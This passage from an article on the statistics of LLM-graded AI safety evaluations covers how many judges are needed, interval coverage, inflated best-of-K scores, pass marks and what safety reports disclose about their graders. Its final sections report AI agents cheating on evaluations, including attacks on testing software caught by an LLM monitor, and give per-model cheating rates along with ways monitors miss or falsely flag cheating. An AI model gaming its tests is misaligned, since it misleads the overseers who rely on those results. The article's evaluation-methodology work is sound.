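For 95% confidence that the average over all acceptable judges is below 5%, the margin of 2 points must be at least 1.645 times the standard error. With one judge, that is 1.645 × 1.5 = 2.5 points, which is too much. With two judges it is 2.5 / √2 = 1.7 points, which is enough. In general, the number of judges has to be at least

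(1.645 × standard deviation between judges / margin)²

The result here is 1.5, which rounds up to 2. Conversely, a claim based on one judge and a margin of 2 points can tolerate a standard deviation between judges of at most 1.2 points.

Extra transcripts don't reduce the variation between judges, but the evaluator still needs enough of them to keep the sampling error small. At a rate of 3%, 1,000 transcripts give a sampling error of 0.54 points. Combined with the variation between two judges, this requires a margin of 1.96 points, so the claim only just holds. With 500 transcripts, the required margin rises to 2.15 points and the claim fails.

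The rule treats the figure of 1.5 points as known. If it comes from three judges, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.8 to 9.4 points. The evaluator should then replace 1.645 with a value from the *t* distribution, which allows for a standard deviation estimated from few observations:

| Judges | Margin needed if the 1.5 is known | Margin needed if the same judges supplied the 1.5 |
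|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | No estimate possible |
| 2 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

On this stricter calculation, a margin of 2 points requires at least four judges. An evaluator who can't find four suitable judges could limit the claim to a named panel, so that variation between judges no longer counts as sampling error. Neither approach accounts for a bias that all the judges share.

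### More data can make an interval worse

Most evaluations with one judge report an interval that reflects only the number of cases. As the sample grows, the interval shrinks around that judge's own average, which may not be the average over other judges. In the example with a rate of 3%, an interval calculated this way contains the average over all judges less and less often:

| Transcripts | Reported 95% interval | How often it contains the average over judges |
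|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 3.3 points | 86% |
| 1,000 | ± 1.1 points | 49% |
| 10,000 | ± 0.3 points | 18% |

Messing found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena. He took the average verdict of three judges under five prompt wordings as the target, and checked how often the interval from a single judge and wording contained it. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000. Intervals that accounted for variation between judges and wordings contained the target at least 95% of the time. In his analyses of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

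The same variation lets developers inflate their results. If a developer tries K equally good variants and publishes only the best score, the expected gain is the standard deviation of the measurement noise multiplied by the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is about 1.2 for 5 draws, 1.5 for 10 and 2.0 for 27. In the example with a limit of 5%, a developer whose system fails exactly 5% of the time could try ten judges and publish the lowest rate. That rate would average 2.7%, and the apparent margin of 2.3 points would be entirely noise.

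Messing chose 27 because an earlier study had documented that many private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where only the top scorer became public. He estimated the gain in Elo points, the leaderboard's rating scale, for three ways of scoring:

| Scoring method | Gain on the 4,676 comparisons studied | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one wording | 56 | 41 |
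| Three judges, five wordings | 32 | 7 |

A large sample is no protection because, as the second column shows, most of the gain available from a single judge remains as votes accumulate, while the gain from human votes nearly disappears. These are projections of possible gains, so they don't show that any developer gained that much. Some of the difference between real variants would also be genuine improvement. For a safety claim, the simplest precaution is to fix the judges and wordings before seeing any results and to publish how many variants and configurations the developer tried.

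### A verdict on one transcript

The invented grader's error on a single score has a standard deviation of 0.89 points. With a pass mark of 7, a transcript that deserves 6.5 passes if the error is at least +0.5 points, or 0.5 / 0.89 = 0.56 standard deviations, which happens 29% of the time.

The evaluator can reduce wrongful passes by raising the pass mark. A transcript that deserves just under 7 is the hardest to reject, so holding its chance of passing to 5% is enough to protect against all worse ones:

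stricter mark = 7 + 1.645 × 0.89 = 8.5

For a grader that gives whole numbers, this means a 9 or a 10. The transcript that deserves 6.5 now passes only about 1% of the time. But a transcript that deserves an 8, which is well above the real requirement, fails about 70% of the time. Averaging scores from several configurations makes the stricter mark less wasteful:

| Scores averaged | Error standard deviation | Stricter mark | Chance that a true 8 passes | Chance that a true 9 passes |
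|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.89 | 8.47 | 30% | 72% |
| Unlimited calls to one configuration | 0.63 | 8.04 | 47% | 94% |
| One call to each of three configurations | 0.52 | 7.85 | 61% | 99% |
| One call to each of nine configurations | 0.30 | 7.49 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The tolerable noise depends on how many good transcripts the evaluator is willing to reject. If a transcript with a true score of 8 must pass at least 95% of the time, and wrongful passes at the boundary must stay at or below 5%, the grader's error standard deviation can be no more than about 0.3 points, a third of the standard deviation of a single grader call.

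The 5% is the chance that a borderline transcript passes, not the chance that a passing transcript is bad. In the running example, the average transcript deserves a 6, so a score of 7 is more likely to be too high than too low. If the true values and errors follow normal distributions, a transcript that scores 7 deserves 6.8 on average and has a 60% chance of deserving less than 7. A transcript that scores 8.5 has an 11% chance of deserving less than 7.

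Borderline transcripts need an even higher mark because the grader is noisier on them. With the error standard deviation of 1.64 points from the earlier example, the stricter mark would be 9.7, which almost nothing would reach. When the mark is that high, a single grader call isn't enough to decide, and a person should read the transcript. If a shared bias makes the grader score half a point too high, the evaluator has to correct the scores or add half a point to the mark.

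### What safety reports disclose about their graders

To apply any of these calculations to a published result, a reader needs the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the variation between judges, or the error in a single score, but few reports provide these figures.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand audited 628 papers and found that only 17% to 20% stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once, while 46% to 67% reported uncertainty of any kind. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated out the variation due to prompts, temperature or interactions.

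System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, can also understate uncertainty. Messing quotes the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, in which OpenAI calculated confidence intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem and warned that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The method doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of problems, and it wouldn't capture a judge's overall harshness either. Messing advises reading such intervals as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

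In February 2026, the US standards agency published NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation. According to Messing, it separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. It also improves on a bare average by splitting the variance into differences between questions and variation within a question. But if an LLM graded the answers, the variation within questions would include both the grader's repeat noise and the tested system's own variability, and a grader's constant harshness would not appear in either part of the variance.

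AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes its grader in more detail than most reports do. AISI used an LLM monitor to look for cheating, such as attacks on the testing software, in transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The team revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how much it missed by checking it against cheating that people had found by hand, but the post doesn't give that estimate. The post presents the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases, which is correct only if false alarms are negligible. The grader in the first example also missed some violations, yet false alarms raised its observed rate to more than twice the true rate.

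This information matters more as rates fall. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are both at 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The tracker's overview page gives the rates without intervals or grader error rates, and links to a separate methodology page.

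If a grader with a specificity of 99.2% decides which runs count as cheating, false alarms alone could produce Astra's entire 0.8% cheating rate. But they couldn't explain the gap between that and Claude's 4.1% if every model's honest runs are equally likely to be flagged. In that case, Astra's result means the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.8%, apart from sampling error, so at least 3.3 of Claude's 4.1 points would be real cheating. Missed cheating could explain the gap only if the grader was about five times less likely to catch Astra's cheating than Claude's.

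Errors concentrated in one scenario are a bigger concern. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so each scenario contributes up to 4 percentage points. If a grader always mistook a permitted shortcut in one scenario for cheating, it could add 4 points to a model's rate, nearly all of the 4.1%. The rates of models that didn't use that shortcut wouldn't change.

The number of runs also matters. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario has only one variant, a single run marked as cheating adds 0.8 percentage points to the cheating rate, which is Astra's entire rate. With the results for each scenario and the grader's error rates on cheating and honest runs, a reader could work out how much of the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% to believe.
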